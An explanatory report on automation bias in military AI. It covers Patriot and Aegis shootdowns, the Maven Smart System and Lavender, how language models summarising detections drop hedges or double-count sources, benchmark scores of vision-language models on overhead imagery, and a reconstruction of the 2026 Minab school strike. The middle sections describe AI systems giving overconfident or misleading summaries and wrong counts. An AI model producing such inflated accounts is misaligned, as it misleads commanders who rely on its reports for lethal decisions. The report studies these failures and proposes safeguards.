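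Researchers have also studied how unreliable an aid can be before people would do better without it. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon put the threshold at about 70 percent reliability. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a study of aids for soldiers, found very little consistency in the threshold, which depended on the conditions and on which result the researchers measured. An aid could therefore help people in one respect and harm them in another.

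The same study found that participants' ratings of trust and workload changed less than their performance did. Analysts may therefore not notice that a tool is worsening their performance. To find out, a headquarters would have to compare their results with and without the tool, since asking whether they find it useful could give the wrong answer.

### Searching for rare objects

People searching images miss objects more often when those objects are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Most military imagery contains no target, so analysts are likely to face the harder task, in which targets are rare.

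A detector can help analysts by gathering likely targets into a smaller set of images. Suppose 1,000 images contain ten launchers, each in a different image, and the detector flags 50 images, including eight of the ten with launchers. Launchers appear in 16 percent of the flagged images, compared with 1 percent of the full set, so an analyst who reviews the flagged images should miss fewer. But the other 950 images contain only two launchers, or one in every 475 images. An analyst who searches those will find almost nothing and will probably overlook launchers more often than in the full set.

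### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards them. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. In two of their 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system for more than 35 years, recounts both cases in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

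Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before any launch. The system remained in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

This precaution did not prevent the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's sensor then searched for the missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

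The Tornado case fits the usual description of automation bias, in which people trust a wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the system was in automatic mode. Requiring a human to take the last step offers little protection if that person misunderstands what the step will do.

Hawley attributes both cases partly to the Army's training, which emphasised rote drills and taught crews to trust the system. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened that trust, and the Army then reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992 and so had a stake in being proved right, but the Army's own inquiry also criticised the drills.

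The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against air attack, has nearly the same automatic functions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts how the two services used these functions. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify each radar track, even when the system can do so automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

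This more sceptical policy also failed once. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

*What is Human in Judgment?* presents the Vincennes case as algorithm aversion and says the crew rejected Aegis's output. The 2024 report says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People can misread a correct display under stress without distrusting it, so the case is weak evidence of under-trust. A few accidents under different conditions also cannot show which service's policy was safer.

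### Fast review, from Maven to Lavender

Maven's users review many more detections than a Patriot crew does. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." This resembles automation bias, but Kraus, who quotes the officer, does not say how many of the accepted detections were wrong. Quick agreement may have been reasonable if the algorithm was marking tanks in an open field.

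Another officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. The published figures don't show how much of that time he spends examining the target. If he used to spend 90 seconds copying coordinates between systems, he had only 30 seconds left to examine the target, and Maven may now give him more. If he spent most of the two minutes studying the target, he now has much less chance to catch an error.

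Maven also changes which decisions people make. Manson told Hendrix that the developers counted six points where a human took part in the process leading to a strike. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth a person was moving into a supervisory role. Commanders still made the final decision to strike, but there were fewer earlier stages where someone might have noticed a mistake.

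In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, marked people as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

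In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call reports that checks lasted only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. A footnote cannot settle the matter, but if commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate, training individual officers to be more sceptical would change little, because the errors would result from the rules.

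If the reported check took place, it could have caught only some kinds of error. A 10 percent error rate among 1,000 marked people would mean 100 mistakes. Confirming that each target was male would remove any women, but would not reveal men the system had wrongly linked to an armed group.

### When the reviewer sees only what the machine saw

An analyst looking at the same image as the detector can often notice when the detector has misread it, for example by labelling a rock as a truck. This check is much less useful when the image lacks the necessary information, such as whether a launcher is a decoy or who now uses a warehouse.

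This invented example compares two detectors that each produce 100 reports. An ideal reviewer removes every error visible in the image and keeps every correct report.

| | First detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 70 | 88 |
| Errors visible in the image | 20 | 2 |
| Errors not visible in the image | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all errors the reviewer removes | 67% | 17% |
| Share of remaining reports that are wrong | 12.5% | 10% |

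The reviewer removes two thirds of the first detector's errors but only a sixth of the better detector's. Even though the better detector makes far fewer mistakes, its reports that pass review are almost as likely to be wrong as the first detector's. Giving the reviewer ten minutes per report instead of 45 seconds would make no difference, because the ideal reviewer has already used all the information in the image.

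Analysts who review a detector's output tend to have trouble with the same images as the detector, such as a blurred shape under trees. The box and label that the detector adds to an image may also suggest an interpretation before the analyst has formed one. When the analyst agrees with the detector, the commander may count two opinions, although both depend on the same image and the detector's may have influenced the analyst's.

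To catch the remaining errors, the reviewer needs evidence that the detector did not use, such as radar data, the date of the target database entry or a report from someone who has recently seen the site. The review of the target in Minab depended on such evidence. Hart warns that analysts are less able to notice false information the further they are from the original data. An analyst who receives only a map symbol labelled "launcher" cannot catch even the errors visible in the image.

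### Confidence scores and explanations

Showing a confidence score beside each box could direct analysts to the reports that most need checking. Some people do respond to such signals. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The description made little difference to the matched public sample.

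Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust. But the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets were trusting a label that told them nothing about which adviser was more likely to be right. Trusting such labels is sensible when they are honest, but the result also shows how a poorly calibrated score could mislead an analyst. The overconfident Air Force program described earlier would have discouraged much-needed checks.

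Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can both reduce under-trust and increase automation bias. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who had seen an aid fail trusted it again after being told why it might make mistakes. They then relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

A medical experiment measured both effects. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI model.

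| Advice | Change in accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard one did good, and explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from it. The small difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Although X-rays differ from aerial images, the clinicians were trained professionals, and a highlighted region of an X-ray is similar to the explanations that developers propose for detectors. Highlighting the wheels of a suspected launcher shows an analyst what influenced the model, but not whether the object is a decoy.

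### Independent judgements and second readers

Another remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This stops them from simply adopting its answer, and any disagreement prompts a closer look. In both aircraft experiments every participant answered first, so the researchers could not measure how much this helped. It did not eliminate automation bias, since some participants abandoned correct answers after wrong advice. Automation bias might be more common in the Maven Smart System, where the detector's box is already on the image when the analyst opens it.

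Analysts lose much of the time that the detector saves if they judge images before seeing its output. They cannot do this for every image without returning to the workload they had before Maven. They could do it for every target that someone proposes to strike and for a random sample of images, which would also reveal vehicles that the detector missed.

Second readers are likely to repeat the first reader's mistakes, so they should not see the first decision and should preferably consult another source. Adding more people is not enough by itself. On the Vincennes, several trained people worked from the same alarming reports and reached the same wrong conclusion.

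### Training and time limits

The best evidence that training can improve analysts' judgement comes from a lesson on AI-generated pictures by Kamali's team. The instructor used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones as examples, and analysts with different levels of forensic experience became more accurate. The team randomised the order of the tests, so the gain was probably not due to easier pictures in the second half. A similar lesson could show analysts a detector's typical mistakes, though nobody appears to have tested whether this would make them better at reviewing its reports.

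Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and crews often moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient.

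There is less evidence on time limits. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to accept AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter time. A minimum review time would probably help analysts catch visible errors that they miss in haste. It would do little if they let the time pass without checking or had no other source to consult.

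A unit can test its analysts by adding images with known answers to their normal work, including some in which the detector has made a false report or missed a vehicle. This measures automation bias under real conditions and makes errors common enough that analysts have a reason to keep checking. The unit would have to remove any reports based on the test images before they reached a strike list.

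The Maven Smart System may already hold some of the other data a unit would need. People told Manson that every piece of data in such systems carries a tag that investigators can follow. A headquarters could use such records to measure how long analysts spend on each report and how often they reject one. If a test on local images shows that 10 percent of a detector's reports are false, but analysts accept 99 percent of all its reports, they are accepting at least nine false reports out of every hundred it produces.

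## What do language models add to intelligence reports?

A commander may read a sentence about a detection without ever seeing the image behind it. In the Maven Smart System (MSS), a language model can write that sentence. Language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and they answer a question by producing likely words one after another. In doing so, they can leave out uncertainty that was in the original reports.

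### What the models do in the Maven Smart System

Users of MSS can ask questions about its data in ordinary language. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes several tools built on language models. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets staff who cannot program build small functions around a model. A model also helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

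Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an assistant received detections from drones and recommended next steps. Neither Batir nor Palantir gave an error rate.

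Early reports on the war with Iran left it unclear whether a language model chose targets. The model in MSS at the time was Anthropic's Claude. The system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them, according to a Washington Post account relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that made the rest of MSS easier to use and did not itself recommend targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents. All three accounts can be true if other parts of MSS produced the list and Claude handled the text. Even then, a summary could influence which targets an officer approved.

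The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that MSS had switched months earlier, and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Users' preferences and Grok's speed are poor evidence of accuracy. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department also uses models from Google and Nvidia, and that people building applications choose among them.

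An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that works out to a drop from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's comparison may leave out the time that other staff spend checking targets.

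Neither man's estimate measures correctness. If 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong, a team that goes through 100 a day will face two wrong ones. At five times the speed, it will face ten a day and have a fifth of the time to find each one.

### How a detection becomes a confident sentence

In the earlier example, a detector marked a vehicle beside a warehouse as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.82. If an officer asks what is at the warehouse, a language model might answer, "A missile launcher is parked beside the warehouse." That answer omits the score, the fact that software made the identification, and the trees that hid half of the vehicle.

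A summary has to be shorter than its sources, and qualifications are easy to cut because sentences still make sense without them. The detector may also output only a label and a numerical score, so the language model has to supply the other words, and it can choose the wrong ones even if it keeps the number. If it writes that the vehicle is "82 percent likely" to be a launcher, it treats the score as a probability, which is right only if the detector is well calibrated.

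Totals can mislead in the same way. In the district with 40 launchers, the detector made 50 reports at its low threshold, and 30 of them were correct. If a language model summarizes these reports as "the district contains 50 launchers", it overstates the number by a quarter.

Searching for patterns over time can produce a worse error. The same detector made 25 reports at the high threshold. If someone lowers the threshold on Tuesday, the number of reports doubles even though no launcher has moved. A model that compares Monday with Wednesday may conclude that the enemy is massing launchers for an attack. The model could avoid this mistake if its input included the threshold change, but a list of detections might not show it.

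Leaving out a hedge also changes what readers believe. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. A sentence with the words "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, a plain statement averaged 78, and one that began "I'm positive" averaged 90. These are single examples about different facts, so the 23-point gap between the first two is only a rough guide. Ratings of the hedged sentence ranged from 45 to 65.

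### Three reports from one image

A model can also overstate the evidence when it combines several reports. In this invented example, an officer asks it to summarise everything known about the warehouse, and it finds three reports.

| Report | Wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's record | "Launcher, score 0.55" | Monday's satellite image |
| Analyst's note | "Possible launcher under trees" | Monday's satellite image |
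| Message from an ally | "Suspected launcher at warehouse" | The analyst's note |

The model writes, "Three reports confirm a missile launcher at the warehouse." Each report was tentative, and all three depend on one picture.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose staff put the chance of a launcher at 20 percent, or odds of one to four, before the image arrived, and that the image is twice as likely to look this way if a launcher is present as if one is absent. The image then doubles the odds to one to two, or 33 percent. A reader who believes there are three independent confirmations, each as strong as the image, will double the odds three times, to two to one, or 67 percent.

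A more accurate summary would read, "A launcher at the warehouse is unlikely, at about one chance in three. All three reports depend on Monday's satellite image, in which trees hide part of the vehicle." To write this, the model has to identify the analyst's note as the source of the ally's message. If the message does not name its source, even a better model may not be able to do so.

### Likelihood and confidence

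American intelligence agencies have standard terms for such estimates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, lists them in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts choose a term from either of the first two columns and should avoid mixing the columns.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
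| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

By this scale, a launcher at the warehouse is unlikely, but a reader who counts the image three times will think it likely.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported the judgement is, based on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. It also requires them to separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations, and describe anything that affects the quality of a source, such as its age or possible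 deception.

A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) uses two imaginary countries to illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and add that confidence in this judgement is moderate. It would be nonsensical to call the invasion almost certain and then express low confidence, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

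The 2019 paper, which ODNI released only in 2024, also found that the agencies disagreed about what confidence levels mean. They used different criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". A language model that learned from such reports would have inconsistent examples to imitate.

A detector's confidence score measures neither of these things, but a language model that receives "confidence 0.82" might write "high confidence". An intelligence officer would take this to mean that the judgement has a strong basis, when the basis could be a single blurred picture. The Air Force program described earlier estimated its accuracy at 90 percent, which would be "very likely" on the directive's scale, but its actual accuracy was about 25 percent, which would be "unlikely".

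*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) tested whether language models understand these terms. It used one set of questions to test whether models had learned the probabilities that people attach to such words, and another to test whether they could reason with several uncertain facts at once. The models of 2022 were far weaker than current ones, so the results are a poor guide to today's systems. Even a model that understands "unlikely" may leave the word out of a summary.

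There appears to be no public test of whether the models now in MSS preserve such wording, or of how well calibrated their own estimates are. Testers could give a model reports with known hedges and count how many it keeps, drops or strengthens. To check calibration, they could collect statements the model labels "likely" and see whether 55 to 80 percent of them prove correct.

A model would have to be very reliable to preserve every hedge in a long report. If it keeps each hedge 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a summary of ten hedged findings has about a 60 percent chance of keeping them all. Intelligence also passes through several headquarters. If three of them each use the model to summarise the version they receive, a given hedge has about an 86 percent chance of appearing in the last summary.

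### Models that read overhead images

Some language models accept images as well as text, so an officer could show one a satellite picture and ask how many vehicles are in it. *RRS-10K* (July 2026) tested such models on questions about overhead images. The table gives their scores out of 100 on three of the tasks.

| Model, July 2026 test | Is an object present? | Counting objects | Locating objects |
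|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 61.4 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.9 | 59.3 | 0.0 |

Even the two best models lost about 14 points on the basic question of whether something is there. Three of the four were much worse at counting, while GPT-4o, which did worst on the basic question, scored only about five points lower on counting. Gemini scored zero for locating objects. A model this capable would probably find some, so it may have given its coordinates in a format that the scoring software did not accept.

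GPT-5.4 did best at identifying changes between images, scoring 94.4 percent. This is encouraging for tasks such as spotting a new wall around a building, although someone still has to supply images from suitable dates. *VLRS-Bench* (February 2026) found that models struggled with harder questions about time, such as how a landscape would develop. A model may therefore notice a new wall but fail to work out what it means for how the site is used.

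A newer model can also be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 41 for classifying scenes, compared with 77 for the much older GPT-4o. A headquarters that replaces one model with another, as the Pentagon did with Claude, would need to repeat its tests for every task that matters to it.

Questions that require a number seem especially difficult for language models. In *USAI-Quant* (2026), models correctly answered fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions about overhead images of built-up areas, and they did worse when they had to supply the answer themselves. They also tended to rely more on keywords in the question than on the image. If models used by the military have the same weakness, a leading question such as "How many launchers are beside the warehouse?" could produce a number even if the vehicles were cranes.

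*Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision–Language Models* (May 2026) likewise found that general-purpose models struggled with numerical estimates. Further training on a small amount of suitable data improved them substantially. The two papers describe their benchmarks in nearly the same words, so they are probably not independent evidence.

These scores may understate what language models can do now, because developers have since released stronger ones. The scores also matter less where a specialised detector examines the image and the language model receives only a list of detections, which ordinary software can count exactly. They matter more if an officer asks a language model to check the detector's work against the image.

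There appear to be no public scores for how well current models decline to answer questions about overhead images, and RRS-10K's main comparison does not include this task. This is a serious gap, because the right answer about a shape under trees may be that nobody can tell. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. If testers also subtracted three points for each wrong answer, answering would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75 percent.

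A mediocre model can be much more useful if it declines to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a model answers 100 counting questions and gets 59 right, and 30 of its 40 lowest-confidence answers are wrong. If it had declined those 40 questions, it would have given 49 right answers and 11 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered would have risen from 59 to 82 percent, and analysts would have known in which 40 images to count the objects themselves.

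### What a wider search could find

Language models can help most when there is more text than staff could read. Suppose a target list has 1,000 sites, with 50 public documents about each. At three minutes per document, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them, or more than a year of full-time work. A model could read them all much sooner, including those in languages that few staff know.

An internet search might have revealed that a listed target in Minab was a school. Albergotti argues that such a search could have prevented the strike, and notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But Claude was already part of MSS on the day of the attack, so having a language model available was not enough. Someone has to ask the model about the target, and the model needs access to the public record. MSS runs on classified networks, where a model may be able to search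 only the public material that staff have brought in.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that US Central Command has since added more public information to its targeting process. It also reports that MSS has undergone dozens of changes and can now recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies. It is unclear how much of this work language models do, and some of it may not need them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times suggestion that software could compare targets with public maps and flag conflicts for people to review.

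Using a model to look for reasons to doubt a target is safer than using it to confirm one. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sites have the wrong function in the database. A model flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980. At half an hour each, staff need about 33 hours to check all 65 flags. False flags waste some of that time, but finding a real error may save lives. The model still misses four wrong entries, so unflagged sites still need the usual review.

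### Source links, repeated questions and human checks

One safeguard is to link every sentence in a summary to the report behind it, so that a reader can check whether the report supports the sentence. Links alone would not expose the error about the warehouse, because the three reports are separate documents. Catching that error requires a record of each report's original source. If all three carried the number of Monday's satellite image, ordinary software could group them before the language model received them.

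Developers can also have software copy the detector's score, the date of the image and the name of the sensor into fixed fields beside the summary, so they don't have to rely on the model to preserve uncertainty. The model might still write an overconfident sentence, but the reader would have the original information next to it.

Asking the same question several times can reveal an unstable answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 20 percent of its attempts, at random. If staff ask five times and take the majority answer, it will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. Repetition helps only with random errors. If the model gets the relationship between the warehouse reports wrong, it may give the same wrong answer all five times. A second company's model might reveal the problem, though it would be using the same reports.

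Changing the question can be more useful than repeating it. If an officer asks "What else could this vehicle be?" or "What evidence is there against a launcher?", the model is more likely to mention the trees and the low score. If its answer changed with the wording, that would also show that the answer depended more on the wording than on the evidence.

People still have to check a language model's summary, and they may accept fluent text as readily as a box that an object detector draws on an image. Opening the original reports makes them more likely to find errors and can also reveal text that an adversary has planted. The Yeshiva World reports that, according to Pentagon officials, MSS cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases by itself. This keeps a model's mistakes out of the permanent record, but a correct warning also does not change that record until a person updates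 the entry.

Properly checking a model's summary uses up some of the time the model saves. If a model cuts a 50-minute task to ten minutes, but an analyst then spends 15 minutes comparing the summary with its sources, the task takes 25 minutes and is only twice as fast as before, instead of five times.

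## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles apparently hit their intended target. The target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for years. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials.

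### From naval base to school

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls had been painted blue and pink.

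When the school opened is less certain. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the building became a school more than a decade before the attack. Officials told the Times that the building had not always been a school and that its opening date was unclear.

The school was also easy to find online. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters (2026) investigation in The Business Standard, reports that the school had kept a website for years and that archived copies show it was next to a Guard compound. However, more than 30 Iranian schools share its name, and they mainly serve families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions. An analyst who searched by name alone might have found the wrong school.

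### An entry that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps US forces develop targets, gave Central Command an entry whose code marked the building as military. Officers there used this data to create the strike coordinates, according to people who described the preliminary findings to the Times. Two sources told Reuters that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

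When a DIA entry is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery or data from the NGA. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error, or whether the DIA had newer information. Part of the reason may be that the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy.

At least one analyst had noticed the change. A US official told the AP that an analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the discovery did not spread widely enough among military and intelligence staffs, and the people who developed targets did not know about it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN reported that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings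 never reached the database. Drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that at least some analysts had seen the changes. These accounts may all describe the same discovery. In each of them, information that someone in US intelligence had was missing from the target database.

The Pentagon's no-strike lists, which cover sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques, are another record that might have protected the school. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said the centre's work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) also describes the centre as dramatically scaled back.

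Bryant is one of the few people in this case to speak under his own name, though he may want to show that his former office mattered. The cuts cannot explain the original mistake, because the school was already separate from the base about nine years before Hegseth took office in 2025. But they may have removed one of the last chances to correct it.

### Warnings and the first day

In the weeks before the war, officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets. This greatly increased the amount of intelligence to review, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites the Washington Post.

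Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking. The platform staff used to develop targets also had built-in alerts, according to The New Arab. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war, Common Dreams reports.

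The reported warnings were about the age of the records, and none seems to have identified this building as a school. An old record is often still correct, especially for a fixed military base. If most entries on a list carry the same warning, commanders may come to treat it as routine.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, they struck at least one target every 86 seconds on average, more than twice the rate for the month. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because staff had prepared many of them in advance.

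The Minab base was probably a deliberate target, according to military experts who spoke to Albergotti. It would have been chosen ahead of time from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers examined. Staff would normally have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Time pressure therefore mattered most during that last review and in the weeks before it.

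Analysts may have been able to do a basic check of the first day's targets. If comparing an old image with a new one took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. The Times reports that the DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working at the US combatant commands. These analysts had other work, and staff may have had to review several thousand candidates to choose the first 1,000. But what was feasible is also a legal question, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out.

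### The strike and the death toll

The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close.

Reports of when the missiles hit vary by more than half an hour. The provincial governor said they hit at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, collected several later times, including 11:16 from an injured teacher and 11:20 from an Iranian newspaper. The later times fit the account of a mother who said a teacher called her at 11, minutes before the attack.

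Most of the witnesses Airwars cites say two missiles hit the school, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. The wider attack left signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to the Reuters investigation. The Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

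| Reported deaths | Who reports them |
|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, to Reuters |
| 156, including 120 students | The Minab prosecutor, in April |
| At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars |
| 168 | Iranian state media, in the first days |
| At least 175 | Iranian officials, to The New York Times |
| 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, as cited by CNN |

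Airwars has the best-supported death toll, 157, because it identified all of those people by name. Its upper estimate is 168. The prosecutor's count, which includes a six-month-old foetus, followed forensic work and replaced the earlier official figure of 168. Iranian officials had little reason to lower their own total, so the revision is evidence against the higher figures. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report, gives a total of 182. Most reports give 168 as the total number of dead, but someone may have mistaken it for the number of children and added the adults.

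### An unpublished investigation

By 11 March, the military had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, the Times reported. The Pentagon then opened a formal inquiry into how the mistake had happened, according to NPR (2026). President Trump had at first blamed Iran, and in July suggested that images of American missile debris could be AI-generated. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

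Iran's foreign ministry spokesman called the strike deliberate, according to WBHM's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*. A preliminary US assessment found that the military had not intended to hit a school, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*. The American account fits the other evidence better, because the school building used to be part of the base and the attack also hit the remaining military buildings.

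The inquiry's findings went to Central Command in April. By early July, according to Cohen, the Pentagon had still not asked the DIA for the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace this stage, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Another source told Cohen that the inquiry and the assessment could have been done at the same time.

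Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, O'Connor reports, and does not appear to have done so by early December. By comparison, after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

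### Was AI to blame?

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab base was neither. Officials also told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both articles appeared before the inquiry sent its findings to Central Command.

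Bloomberg's September account, which Chennamkulath summarises, gives AI a larger role. Officials familiar with the inquiry said it had identified outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, also relays Bloomberg's account and adds staff cuts to the list.

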